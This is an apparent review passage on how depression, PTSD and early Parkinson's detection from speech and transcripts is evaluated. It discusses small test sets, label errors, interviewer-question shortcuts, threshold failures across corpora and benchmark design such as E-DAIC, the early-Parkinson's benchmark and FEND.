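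Mental health may be harder to detect from speech. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured average pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in 13,600 daily video diaries from 219 people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks. The participants recorded themselves on their own devices for up to 90 days and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) each day they recorded. Each person's averages barely differed between separate sets of recordings (the correlations were about 0.98), so these measures describe a speaker's usual voice very well. But daily deviations from a person's average barely correlated with that day's symptoms (−0.03 to 0.04). In DAIC-WOZ, no correlation between the averages and PHQ-8 scores was stronger than 0.044.

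This may partly explain why models trained on DAIC-WOZ rely so heavily on speaker identity, since a speaker's usual voice is by far the easiest thing to learn. But the result covers only four simple measures, and an encoder's embedding contains much more information. Researchers could use the same diaries to test whether a foundation model tracks symptoms in speakers from its training data.

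## Unstable rankings on the E-DAIC depression test set

A split without shared speakers prevents the kind of leakage found in DAIC-WOZ, but a ranking can still be unreliable if the test set is small. E-DAIC has an official split of this kind, and most papers compare methods by their scores on its 56 test participants. Ishikawa and Duke cite a 2026 review of depression detection from language in which 73 of 131 performance estimates came from DAIC-WOZ or a dataset derived from it. In their audit, they checked whether the official test set can show which method is best, and whether pipelines that perform well on other depression corpora also work outside those corpora.

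### The official split

Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, divided the 275 participants into 163 for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing. A hidden person operated Ellie in the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, while software did so in the 86 that E-DAIC added. The training and development sets contain both kinds, but the test set contains only interviews run by software, because Ringeval and colleagues wanted to know how the absence of a human operator affects detection. Teams in their competition predicted each person's PHQ-8 total, could submit five sets of predictions and never saw the test labels.

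Most papers now use the split to predict whether a person is depressed and report macro F1. Many authors have the test labels, so they can score any number of attempts. Scores reported "on E-DAIC" also don't always come from the same people. Vyalla, Prasad and colleagues (2026) report a state-of-the-art macro F1 of 0.714 in *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection*, but their 56 evaluation interviews include 12 depressed people, the same number as the development set, while the test set has 17. They also chose their decision threshold on a "validation set" but describe only training and evaluation interviews, so they may have tuned it on the same people whose scores they report. Pattanayak and colleagues treated the test labels as unavailable and made their own split of 122 people.

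Some of the labels are also wrong. *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024) lists 20 participants whom the distributed files mark as not depressed despite PHQ-8 totals of 10 or more. Correcting these labels would raise the number of depressed participants from 66 to 86. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) found that five of the 20 are among the 86 interviews run by software. That group includes the whole test set, so up to five of the 56 test labels may be wrong.

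The differences between methods on the E-DAIC test set are often small. *Dep-LLM* (2026) presents a method that prompts a language model about five themes related to depression and weights its answers by the model's confidence. On the official test set of 56 people, the method classified 42 correctly (75.0%), and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 41 correctly (73.2%). The published F1 scores show that the two made different mistakes. Dep-LLM identified 14 of the 17 depressed people and correctly classified 28 of the 39 others as not depressed, while Gemini got 16 and 25 right. Dep-LLM's 42 came from the best of six underlying language models. With the other five, the same method classified between 36 and 41 people correctly.

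### Ninety-six configurations, ranked twice

Ishikawa and Duke built 96 classifiers by combining eight input sets, two pooling methods and six learning algorithms. The input sets used sound, video features and transcripts, alone or together, and one also included a language model's depression score. They ranked the classifiers by macro F1, first using five-fold cross-validation on the 219 people outside the test set and then on the official test set. They averaged each classifier's results over three random seeds (starting points for the random steps in training).

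The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation ranked 20th on the test set, and the best configuration on the test set had ranked 41st in cross-validation. The two rankings had no configuration in common in their top three and only one in their top five. About a quarter of all pairs of configurations changed order between cross-validation and the test set.

The official test can still separate strong configurations from weak ones, but it gives little help in choosing among the strong ones. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.70, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A typical configuration moved by 15.5 places, compared with about 28 for two unrelated rankings of 96. It is unclear how much a wrong choice would matter, because the audit gives ranks without scores. If the top 40 configurations differed by only 0.02 in macro F1, it would hardly matter.

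Sampling noise is probably not the only cause. The test set has only software-run interviews, so a configuration may do better there for reasons that cross-validation on a mixture of interview types can't reveal. Ishikawa and Duke acknowledge this shift. They also used a threshold of 0.5 to turn every score into a yes or a no. A configuration that ranks people well but rarely scores anyone above 0.5 gets a poor macro F1, so the threshold may explain some of the reshuffling. Ranking configurations by AUC might have been steadier.

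### The bootstrap, step by step

To estimate how much the test ranking depends on the particular people in it, Ishikawa and Duke used a bootstrap. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (2019) recommends the same procedure for competitions:

1. Collect each configuration's predictions for the 56 test participants. Nobody retrains anything after this.
2. Draw 56 participants at random from the 56, putting each one back before the next draw. Some people appear several times, and on average about 20 don't appear at all.
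3. Calculate every configuration's macro F1 on this resample and rank them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (here 4,000) and count how often each configuration comes first.

Suppose the two systems in the 42-to-41 result above disagree about only five people, the fewest their counts allow. The new method alone is right about three people who are not depressed, and Gemini alone is right about two who are depressed. Everyone else affects both systems equally, so which system is more accurate in a resample depends only on how often these five people are drawn. The new method is ahead in about 59% of resamples, Gemini is ahead in about 25%, and they tie in the rest. If the systems disagree about more people, the gap between these percentages is smaller.

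In the audit, the configuration that won on the official test came first in 32.3% of the resamples, and its rank fell between 1 and 19 in the middle 95% of them. Ishikawa and Duke describe the 32.3% as the probability that this configuration is truly the best. That interpretation is too strong, and the figure is probably too high, because every resample is drawn from the 56 people on whom the configuration already won. This gives it an advantage that it would not have with new people.

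However, 32.3% is far above the roughly 1% that each of 96 equally good configurations would get by chance. Many of the 96 are also near-copies of each other, such as the same learner with and without video features, and the top rank will always switch easily among near-copies. The wide range of ranks is therefore more informative than the 32.3%. If a paper reports first place on this test without such a range, readers cannot tell whether its method is better than the one in tenth place.

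### Testing on everyone once

Ishikawa and Duke propose leave-one-subject-out cross-validation as an alternative to the official test. The ADReSS organisers used the same method on their training set. On E-DAIC, it gives one prediction for each of the 275 participants and a single macro F1 over all of them, so the score is based on about five times as many people as the official test score.

The two inputs to their model are embeddings of the participant's transcript and the probability of depression that an OpenAI language model gave when prompted with the interview.

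| Model | Macro F1 | AUC | Depressed people found (of 86) | Others cleared (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's probability only | 0.686 | 0.825 | 58 | 138 |
| Trained on transcripts only | 0.621 | 0.647 | 43 | 141 |
| Both | 0.723 | 0.768 | 54 | 155 |

To their knowledge, 0.723 is the highest score reported under this protocol. The model with both inputs achieved it, but the language model alone had a clearly higher AUC and identified four more depressed people. Which model is better depends on whether a clinic wants to rank patients most accurately or classify them most accurately at one threshold.

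The protocol needs 275 training runs, which is manageable for a small network on stored embeddings but takes a lot of compute for anyone fine-tuning an encoder with hundreds of millions of weights. It also cannot answer the question that Ringeval and colleagues built the official split to answer, because every training set now contains many software-run interviews.

Leaving one person out also slightly changes the share of depressed people in the training data, which can bias the AUC. When that person is depressed, 85 of the remaining 274 are depressed (31.0%), and otherwise 86 are (31.4%). *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) shows that a program could get a perfect AUC without looking at any recordings, by outputting this share with the sign reversed. Ordinary models instead tend to pull their predictions towards the training average,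 so depressed people get slightly lower scores than they should. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23.

The bias therefore usually makes a model look worse. Austin and colleagues fix it by also removing one random training participant with the opposite label, which keeps the class balance constant. In four published biomedical analyses, this raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. The bias could explain part of the table above, because it affects the AUCs of the two trained models but not that of the language model, whose probability involves no training on E-DAIC.

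Leave-one-subject-out testing does not prevent selection either. Ishikawa and Duke correctly chose the model's settings and decision threshold inside each training set. But researchers can still publish the best of many designs, as they can on ADReSS, and no untouched participants remain to test whether the best result was luck. If 0.723 becomes the score to beat, the same competition could start again on this larger set. It would move more slowly, because classifying one more person correctly raises the score much less among 275 people than among 56.

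### When a ranking survives and a threshold does not

New participants from the same corpus are still an easy test compared with a different corpus. Ishikawa and Duke took a published pipeline for CMDC, a corpus of Chinese interviews, that had seemed close to solving its task. It embeds each question and answer with a Chinese language model, estimates a probability of depression for each with logistic regression, and averages these into a score per person. On new speakers from CMDC it had an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUC of about 0.98. They then applied it unchanged to four other corpora, with these results:

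| Corpus | Language | People | Macro F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, cut-off 8 | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, cut-off 17 | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, cut-off 24 | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

PDCH consists of depression consultations with clinicians' ratings on the Hamilton scale, and the audit tried three cut-offs for "depressed".

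A macro F1 of 0.265 is far below what a coin would get, which suggests that the pipeline gave everyone the same answer. If a classifier gives all N people the label of a class with n members, that class has an F1 of 2n / (n + N) and the other has 0, so

macro F1 = n / (n + N)

This gives 13/49 = 0.265 for MODMA, where 13 of the 36 people are in the class, and 86/361 = 0.238 for E-DAIC, where 86 people are depressed. Both match the reported scores. PDCH also fits if 9, 35 and 50 people fall below the three cut-offs. The pipeline therefore almost certainly labelled all 275 English speakers depressed and all 62 people in the Chinese consultations not depressed.

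Such a failure may come from the threshold alone. Suppose two healthy people score 0.70 and 0.74 and two patients score 0.80 and 0.90. Both patients score above both healthy people, so the AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 flags all four. Raising the threshold to 0.77 would correct both errors without changing the model. An AUC below 0.5, as on PDCH with the two higher cut-offs, means that the model ranks people no better than chance, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

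MODMA looks like the dataset where a new threshold could help, since an AUC of 0.672 means the ranking still contains some information. But with 13 people in one group and 23 in the other, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.48 to 0.86, so the ranking may be no better than chance. PDCH also poses a different task. If 53 of its 62 people score 8 or more, a pipeline that learned to separate patients from healthy volunteers has to separate milder from more severe patients.

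Lin tested how much a new threshold helps by running 880 versions of an automatic rater on the DAIC-WOZ interviews. The versions combined 11 open language models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules, and none had been trained on the interviews. Two models had nearly the same AUC (0.81 and 0.80) but flagged very different numbers of people at the usual PHQ-8 cut-off of 10. For every 100 people, of whom 30 were depressed, a typical version of Qwen2.5 7B flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while a typical version of Mistral 7B flagged 80 and missed one.

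Lin then used 40 labelled participants to set each rater's threshold so that it flagged about as many people as were depressed. Accuracy on everyone else rose from 61% to 75%, so a clinic could fix much of the problem with a few dozen questionnaires. Thresholds set this way on DAIC-WOZ also worked fairly well on the 86 software-run interviews, where raters flagged 37% of people and 34% were depressed. When Lin instead subtracted each rater's average overestimate in DAIC-WOZ from its scores, the raters flagged only 23%. So a clinic can't assume that a correction from one corpus will work on another, even if both come from the same laboratory.

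Changing a threshold also does not reorder the patients. After the correction, two randomly chosen raters flagged similar numbers of people but still disagreed about one person in five, down from two in five.

The audit's other pipeline, trained on ANDROIDS, combines a sound classifier with a transcript classifier. On CMDC, the sound classifier still tended to rank depressed people above healthy ones (AUC 0.768), but the transcript classifier tended to do the reverse (AUC 0.288). Ishikawa and Duke warn against concluding that sound transfers better than text in general, because the transcript classifier uses an Italian language model. The sound classifier did not transfer reliably either, with an AUC of 0.518 on E-DAIC and 0.482 on MODMA.

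Other studies report milder losses. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) reports that classifiers using sound lost only modest performance when tested on people with multiple sclerosis who spoke another language. When Sadeghi and colleagues trained on facial movements from a German trial and tested on E-DAIC, predictions of the exact PHQ-8 total became very poor, but the AUC for depressed against not depressed reached 0.70. Predicting a total requires the right scale as well as the right order, while AUC depends only on order, so part of the ranking seems to have survived here too.

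### Talk about symptoms

Text classifiers usually beat sound classifiers on E-DAIC, and Ishikawa and Duke tried to find out what the text classifiers respond to. They had a language model rate how much each short stretch of a participant's speech concerned symptoms of depression. They used these ratings to assemble two sets of passages per participant, one with a lot of symptom talk and one with little, and compared the depression probabilities their classifiers gave to the two sets.

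The text classifier's probability was 0.422 higher on average on the symptom passages, while the sound classifier's changed by −0.004. All five random seeds gave the same pattern. Each person served as their own comparison, so differences between people can't explain the result.

Some of the increase must come from participants who are not depressed. Even if all 86 depressed participants had gone from 0 to 1, the average over all 275 would have risen by only 0.31. The other 189 must therefore have risen by at least 0.16 on average, so the classifier partly reacts to the topic, whether or not the speaker is depressed. The flat result for sound could mean that sound carries the same information whatever the topic, or that the sound classifier learned almost nothing. The ratings also come from a single language model that nobody checked against clinicians.

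Ishikawa and Duke do not think this makes the text classifiers invalid. Clinicians diagnose depression largely by asking about mood, sleep and appetite, so what people say about them is proper evidence. But the finding does rule out the more ambitious claim that the classifiers have discovered subtle signs of depression in how people speak about any topic.

That defence covers the participant's words but is weaker for those of Ellie, the interviewer. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained two kinds of text classifier on the 107 training interviews, once with only the participant's words and once with only Ellie's, and tested them on the 35 development interviews. One classifier, a long-document version of BERT, had a macro F1 of 0.72 from the participants' words and 0.84 from Ellie's. The other, a network that links words to the interviews they occur in, had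 0.85 and 0.88. These scores correspond to 26 and 30 people classified correctly by the first model, and 30 and 31 by the second, so they don't prove that Ellie's words are the better source. But they do show that a classifier can do about as well without the participant's words.

Classifiers can detect depression from Ellie's questions because those questions depend on the answers. If someone said yes to "have you been diagnosed with depression", the operator usually went on to questions like "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". Burdisso and colleagues found that the words their network relied on were concentrated in the later part of the interview, where Ellie asks about mental health. Their BERT model had a macro F1 of 0.84 with either all of Ellie's questions or only the second half, but 0.60 with only the first half. They then deliberately used this shortcut by labelling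 people depressed only if the classifiers for both sides of the conversation did, and reached 0.90 (32 of 35 people), the best text-only score on these interviews at the time.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on other corpora. In ANDROIDS, where the interviewers are human, the interviewer's side gave a macro F1 of 0.98 and the participant's side 0.79, so any near-perfect score on that corpus is suspect if the classifier has access to the questions. On the official E-DAIC test set, the BERT model scored 0.56 from the interviewer's words and 0.40 from the participant's, and 0.40 is about what a program would get by labelling everyone healthy. Both versions had scored around 0.66 on the development set. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, the participant's words did better, scoring 0.68 against 0.53 for the interviewer's, so the shortcut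 does not always help on new people.

Some researchers argue that the interviewer's questions provide useful context for the answers. Vyalla and colleagues mention the problem but still add the questions to their model, which raised its E-DAIC score from 0.659 to 0.694. Without a comparison that uses only the questions, nobody can tell whether that gain came from context or from the shortcut.

Ishikawa and Duke also let their language model read both sides of the interview, and argue that the shortcut can't arise because the model has no training on E-DAIC labels and passes on only one number. The model certainly can't learn which questions go with which label, but it could still infer from "do you still go to therapy now" that the person has been in therapy. Lin gave models without such training only the interviewer's words and found a median AUC of 0.59, so the effect exists but is much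 smaller than in the trained classifiers.

Even the participant's own words raise a problem if the interview asks the same questions as the form that supplies the label. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) interviewed 110 people recruited at a university, each twice in one session, once about their life history and once with structured questions about depressive symptoms. Language models predicted the structured interview's score almost perfectly from its own transcript, and less well from the life history. But both sets of predictions correlated about equally with a separate questionnaire, the PHQ-9 (roughly 0.54), so the symptom interview gave the models no advantage in predicting a different measure of depression.

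E-DAIC lies between these two interviews. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 before they met Ellie, and Ellie asks about sleep and therapy as well as work and family. Testing whether a text classifier adds anything to the form's eight questions would require an outcome other than the form's total, such as a clinician's diagnosis, which the corpus lacks.

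## A benchmark for early Parkinson's disease

Studies of early Parkinson's disease do not agree on which patients are early, whereas studies that use E-DAIC share one definition of depression. For a benchmark published in May 2026, Zhong and colleagues chose one definition of early disease, kept only the recordings they could check against it, and ran three existing methods on the same speakers. They focused on early patients because neurologists can generally recognise the disease once its movement symptoms are clear, so a speech test would be most useful before then.

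### What "early" meant

Doctors mostly use two scales to describe how far the disease has progressed. The Hoehn and Yahr scale has five stages. In stage 1 the symptoms affect one side of the body, in stage 2 they affect both sides but balance is still normal, and in stage 5 the person needs a wheelchair or stays in bed. The MDS-UPDRS is longer and scores many symptoms, with up to 132 points for movement alone.

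Studies define "early" Parkinson's disease differently. *Does Language Matter for Early Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech?* groups patients by MDS-UPDRS score. In *Early biomarkers of Parkinson's disease based on natural connected speech* (2017), a public dataset, the 30 early patients had not yet started treatment. ParkCeleb, the corpus described in *Unveiling Early Signs of Parkinson's Disease*, has recordings of 40 celebrities that go back ten years before their diagnosis. According to Zhong and colleagues, many other papers use the word "early" without separating patients by stage.

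Zhong and colleagues took their rule from an earlier study of remote movement tests. Under this rule, Parkinson's disease is early if the patient's Hoehn and Yahr stage is 2 or lower and at most five years have passed since diagnosis. The table applies three definitions to four hypothetical patients.

| Patient | "Untreated" | "Stage 2 or lower" | Benchmark's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed 3 months ago, stage 1, no drugs | Early | Early | Early |
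| Diagnosed 3 years ago, stage 2, takes levodopa | Not early | Early | Early |
| Diagnosed 8 years ago, stage 2, takes levodopa | Not early | Early | Not early |
| Diagnosed 1 year ago, stage 3, takes levodopa | Not early | Not early | Not early |

They preferred stages to MDS-UPDRS scores because no widely accepted cutoff scores separate early from later disease. They rejected "untreated" as a criterion because many patients start levodopa, the main drug, soon after diagnosis, so a group without it would have unusually mild disease. They call the five-year limit a practical compromise. The five years start at diagnosis, so someone who saw a doctor late can still be "early" after many years of symptoms.

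The rule makes studies comparable, but it can't correct a wrong diagnosis, and the high error rate that Ng and colleagues report covers the same first five years. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) cites higher accuracy for the disease in general, with specialists right about 80% to 84% of the time. At either rate, some of the benchmark's early patients probably have a different illness.

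### Two corpora that qualify

A definition of early Parkinson's is only useful for corpora that record the details it requires. Zhong and colleagues screened the datasets available to researchers and found only two that give both stage and time since diagnosis. PC-GITA has 50 patients and 50 controls from Colombia, and NeuroVoz has 53 patients and 55 controls from Spain. They dropped EWA-DB, a Slovak corpus, because it accepted patients up to ten years after diagnosis but does not give the time since diagnosis for each patient. Its owners could make it usable by releasing those figures.

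The two corpora contain fewer early patients than their totals suggest. In *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, Kopar and colleagues report an average time since diagnosis of 10.7 years for the Spanish-language corpus with 50 patients, which is PC-GITA, so many of its patients are past the five-year limit. The average is 6.7 years in their Czech corpus and 0.6 years in their German one, which has 88 patients. The benchmark does not include the German corpus, which would be the obvious one to add.

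According to *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026), NeuroVoz also lacks a standard measure of how impaired a person's speech is, although it has clinical details such as disease duration, stage and medication. Without this measure, it is hard to tell whether a classifier missed an early patient because of its own error or because the patient still speaks normally.

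### The protocol

Zhong and colleagues used only the speaking tasks that both corpora contain, and trained and tested on each separately: holding the vowel "aah", repeating "pa-ta-ka" quickly, and reading sentences aloud. They converted every recording to a single channel at 16,000 measurements per second and scaled it to the same peak volume, because loudness varied within and between the corpora. This removes information about absolute loudness, including the quiet voice typical of the disease. They did not denoise the recordings, although Jouaiti and Ma's classifiers did nearly as well on NeuroVoz's silences as on its whole recordings.

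The speakers are split into five fixed folds. Each fold has a test set of 6 early patients and 6 controls and a validation set of the same size, with the remaining speakers available for training. The test sets are balanced by sex and include 30 early patients in total. The early patients have the same average age as the patients overall (66 years), but this comparison does not include the controls.

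In each fold, Zhong and colleagues kept the version of the model with the highest AUC on the validation set. They then chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 for patients on that set and applied it unchanged to the test set. They repeated every training run with five random seeds and reported the average and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures only how much the score changes when the same model is retrained. It doesn't include the larger uncertainty, which is how much the score would change with 30 other patients.

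They scored both single recordings and speakers. For each speaker, they averaged the model's outputs over three vowels, three sentences or ten sentences and kept the same threshold. Averaging ten sentences raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the method, but raised F1 by at most 0.02. Averages vary less than single outputs, so a threshold chosen for single recordings may not suit them.

F1 is a poor guide on this benchmark in any case. Half of the people in each test set are patients, so a program that always answers "Parkinson's" gets an F1 for patients of about

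2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 6) = 0.67

Any model can reach this F1 on the validation set with a low enough threshold, so a test F1 in the 0.60s is no evidence that a method works. AUC is the better metric.

### Two corpora, two different results

The table gives the best result on each corpus and task among three methods trained on patients at all stages. RECA-PD is designed to explain its decisions, BDHPD uses a pretrained speech encoder, and InceptionPD applies an image-recognition network to spectrograms.

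| Task | PC-GITA: method | F1 | AUC | NeuroVoz: method | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pa-ta-ka" | RECA-PD | 0.82 | 0.91 | RECA-PD | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Vowel | RECA-PD | 0.68 | 0.74 | InceptionPD | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Sentences | BDHPD | 0.73 | 0.84 | RECA-PD | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 0.74 | 0.83 | | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Scores are higher on PC-GITA than on NeuroVoz, by an average of 0.09 in F1 and 0.15 in AUC. On NeuroVoz, the average F1 is below that of a classifier that always predicts Parkinson's, and the best AUC for vowels is close to chance. These scores are also slightly too high, because each is the best of three methods on the test data.

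Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the gap comes from the speakers' Spanish or from the recording conditions. Kopar and colleagues have evidence that recording conditions alone can matter this much. They trained classifiers on their main Spanish corpus and tested them on 40 other people who did the same tasks in noisier surroundings, and also did the reverse. Balanced accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average, and by more when the classifiers were trained on the clean recordings. Replacing the test recordings with a second take by the same people lowered it by only 1.9 points.

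The gap may also be partly due to chance. If each corpus supplies 15 of the 30 early patients and 15 controls, the 95% interval for a difference of 0.15 in AUC on one task runs from about −0.1 to 0.4. Averaging over three tasks narrows the interval only somewhat, because the same people perform all three.

The methods did better on women than on men in every comparison, by 0.02 to 0.18 in AUC. Earlier work found the opposite, including *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pre-Trained Audio Embeddings* (Postma and Tejedor-Garcia, 2025), which also used NeuroVoz. Among the early patients, men and women have similar stages, times since diagnosis and MDS-UPDRS scores, so severity does not explain the gap. The comparisons all come from the same few speakers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and a different set of 30 patients could reverse the result.

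As expected, early patients were harder to detect than a mixed group of patients at all stages. The AUC was higher for the mixed group in seven of nine comparisons, and the average difference over all nine was about 0.06. The difference was clearest in sentence reading, where it was 0.10 to 0.11 for all three methods. The mixed group can include early patients, so the difference between early and advanced disease is probably larger. Disease stage still changed the AUC less than the choice of corpus did.

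### More speakers, including private ones

Zhong and colleagues compared four training sets, always with the same controls:

- all remaining patients, at any stage
- a smaller sample of those patients, as many as there are early ones
- early patients only
- early patients plus early patients from a private corpus, up to the size of the first set

With equal numbers of patients, training only on early patients worked better than training on the mixed sample for "pa-ta-ka" and vowels, but worse for sentences. Adding patients helped more consistently. The full set, which covers all stages, had a higher average F1 than the early patients alone for "pa-ta-ka" and sentences. The set with private recordings usually had a higher AUC than the other sets, but about the same F1 as the full set. The added speakers may improve the ranking of people but shift the scores away from the threshold, as happened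 when pipelines moved between depression corpora.

The private recordings come from a Dutch trial of speech therapy, in which 200 patients recorded themselves at home with a phone app. All the controls come from the two Spanish corpora, so a model could learn in training that Dutch speech on a phone means Parkinson's disease. This shortcut can't raise the test scores, because everyone in the test sets comes from PC-GITA or NeuroVoz, but it could waste some of the extra data. Adding private Dutch controls would show how much. The trial's patients probably also have more noticeable speech problems than most people with early Parkinson's disease.

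Many hospitals have recordings they are not allowed to share. Zhong and colleagues keep a separate private track for models trained on such data and tested on the same public folds, so a hospital can take part without releasing anything. Outsiders can't reproduce the results, and a high rank may only mean that a team has data from more patients. The most informative number is the difference between a team's private-track score and its score with the public data alone.

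### Was the comparison fair to the three methods?

RECA-PD had the highest F1 and AUC averaged over the tasks. The benchmark's own team had introduced it the year before (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025, *RECA-PD*). For the benchmark, they ran the released code of all three methods with default settings, so they did not tune their own method. But default settings suit the data and task a method was designed for, and the benchmark differed more from the original data and task of the other two methods than from those of RECA-PD.

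InceptionPD was originally configured for 1.5-second vowels at 8,000 measurements per second. The benchmark gave it up to 10 seconds at 16,000, because 1.5 seconds would cut off most of a sentence. It did comparatively well on vowels and worse on the other tasks. BDHPD was originally trained on several speaking tasks at once, but the benchmark trained it on one at a time, which gave it less material to learn from. All three methods trained for at most 20 passes through the data and stopped after five without improvement, a schedule that may also suit some networks better than others.

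It makes sense to leave the settings alone, because with 12 people in each validation set, tuning would mostly fit noise, and the team that tuned longest would gain the most. But a low score could then come from either a weak method or unsuitable settings. Running each method once as its designers intended, on the task it was built for, and once under the common rules would help to separate these explanations. The current ranking supports the modest conclusion that RECA-PD works at least as well as the other two methods under these conditions. Zhong and colleagues also conclude that a method can provide explanations for its decisions without losing accuracy, but a comparison of three very different networks can't establish this.

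### Choosing a layer

The benchmark's validation sets guard against choosing an encoder's layer by its test score. *Exploiting Speech LLM Representations for Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection* (September 2026) chooses layers this way in one comparison and by validation score in another, so it shows how much the selection method matters. In that study, Giri, Pang and Kawahara tested speech language models, which take in audio and answer in text. When asked directly whether a speaker had Parkinson's disease, these models had an unweighted average recall between 0.46 and 0.58, which is near chance. The researchers therefore trained a logistic regression classifier on the output of each internal layer, using Spanish, German and Czech recordings.

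The table gives two AUCs for each frozen encoder, first with the layer chosen on the test set and then with the layer chosen on validation recordings in the training languages.

| Encoder | All three languages in training | Tested on Spanish only | Tested on Czech only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.911 / 0.903 | 0.828 / 0.702 | 0.755 / 0.695 |
| XLS-R 2B | 0.806 / 0.783 | 0.723 / 0.685 | 0.783 / 0.772 |
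| Whisper large | 0.789 / 0.773 | 0.709 / 0.641 | 0.748 / 0.670 |
| HuBERT large | 0.798 / 0.788 | 0.664 / 0.628 | 0.763 / 0.743 |

The layer chosen on the test set can never score lower, because it is the best of all the layers on that same set. When the training data included all three languages, it scored only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, so chance seems to add little to its score here.

The gap in AUC between choosing the layer on test data and choosing it on validation data grew to as much as 0.126 when the test language was missing from the training data. The validation speakers then spoke other languages, and the layer that worked best for them was often the wrong one for the new language. Choosing by test AUC requires labelled patients in the new language, so it no longer tests transfer to a language without labelled data. For Qwen2-Audio on Spanish, the layer chosen on validation data (0.702)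 did about as well as the average layer (0.700).

The bias also changes comparisons between models. On Spanish, Qwen2-Audio leads XLS-R by 0.105 when the layers are chosen on test data and by 0.017 when they are chosen on validation data. Combining all the layers avoids having to choose one. Giri and colleagues trained a small network to weight the layers for each recording, without any Spanish data, and it reached 0.850 with Qwen2-Audio. But with HuBERT on Czech, it scored 0.722, lower than the single layer.

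Kopar and colleagues were right to choose each layer by cross-validation within the training corpus and keep it fixed in all their transfer tests. Their within-corpus scores are still slightly too high, because they come from the same cross-validation that picked the layer, so some of the drop they measured after transfer is due to this selection bias.

### Tests outside the original data

Few studies test their models on a second corpus. Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 264 studies that used machine learning to detect or grade Parkinson's disease. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies tested a model on an independent dataset. Ten of those reported scores that could be compared between the original and independent data. Performance was lower on the independent data in eight of the ten and higher in two.

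These figures cover nine kinds of data, including brain scans, handwriting and walking, and only 44 of the studies used voice. Two of the ten comparisons used voice, and the AUC fell in both, from 0.98 to 0.78 in one and from 0.89 to between 0.77 and 0.82 in the other. The two rises came from brain scans and brain-wave recordings. Ten studies that chose to publish both numbers are too few to estimate a typical loss. The reviewers also selected the most cited papers for each kind of data and took the best model from each, so the 95.3% reflects the teams' best results.

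One voice study in the review reports 99.4% accuracy on held-out PC-GITA speakers. In Zhong and colleagues' benchmark, the best AUC for early patients from the same corpus is 0.91. These figures aren't directly comparable because they use different measures and cover different patients, but a system that is almost never wrong would have an AUC close to 1.

Nearly all the studies in the review separated people who already had a diagnosis from a comparison group, and the benchmark does the same with recently diagnosed patients and healthy controls. A clinic would also need to tell Parkinson's disease from other illnesses. When Kopar and colleagues applied their Parkinson's classifiers to German recordings of people with dementia, the predicted probabilities of Parkinson's were about as high as for people who had it. A good score on the benchmark also doesn't show that a model can detect the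 disease before a doctor does. Testing that would require recordings of people at risk, such as the 50 in the 2017 dataset with a sleep disorder that often precedes Parkinson's, and several years of follow-up to see who develops it.

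## FEND: speech and text models on 13 datasets

FEND (Foundation model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders), released in December 2025, is much broader than the Parkinson's benchmark, which compared three methods on two corpora. It tests 15 speech models and 13 language models on 13 datasets in English, Chinese, Greek, French and Dutch. Five are for dementia: Pitt and the four challenge sets made since 2020. Six are for depression, including DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and D-VLOG, a collection of English video blogs. The remaining two contain speech from autistic and other children.

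### One recipe for every model

FEND transcribed every recording with a speech recogniser, using SenseVoice for Chinese and Whisper for the other languages. It then ran the audio through each speech model and the transcripts through each language model, keeping all the pretrained weights frozen. A small three-layer network trained on the resulting embeddings made the diagnosis.

Every experiment trained this network for 80 epochs (passes through the training data) with a learning rate of 0.001, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The team reports accuracy (which it calls "weighted accuracy"), unweighted average recall (which it calls "unweighted accuracy") and weighted F1, and mostly ranks models by weighted F1.

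FEND holds the settings fixed so that any difference between two scores would come from the pretrained models, but a single learning rate can suit some embeddings better than others. In the simplest form of training, the correction to each weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If one encoder's embeddings are ten times as large as another's, the corrections are therefore ten times as large too. The corrected weights then multiply those larger inputs, so one step changes the output 100 times as much. Rescaling the embeddings first would remove this difference, but FEND's description of the training does not mention it.

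The same group had run into this problem in *ParaLBench* (2024), a benchmark of speech models on tasks such as recognising emotion, accent and depression. They used a learning rate of 0.0005 for embeddings but a tenth of that for hand-designed sound features, because the larger rate made the results for those features fluctuate a lot.

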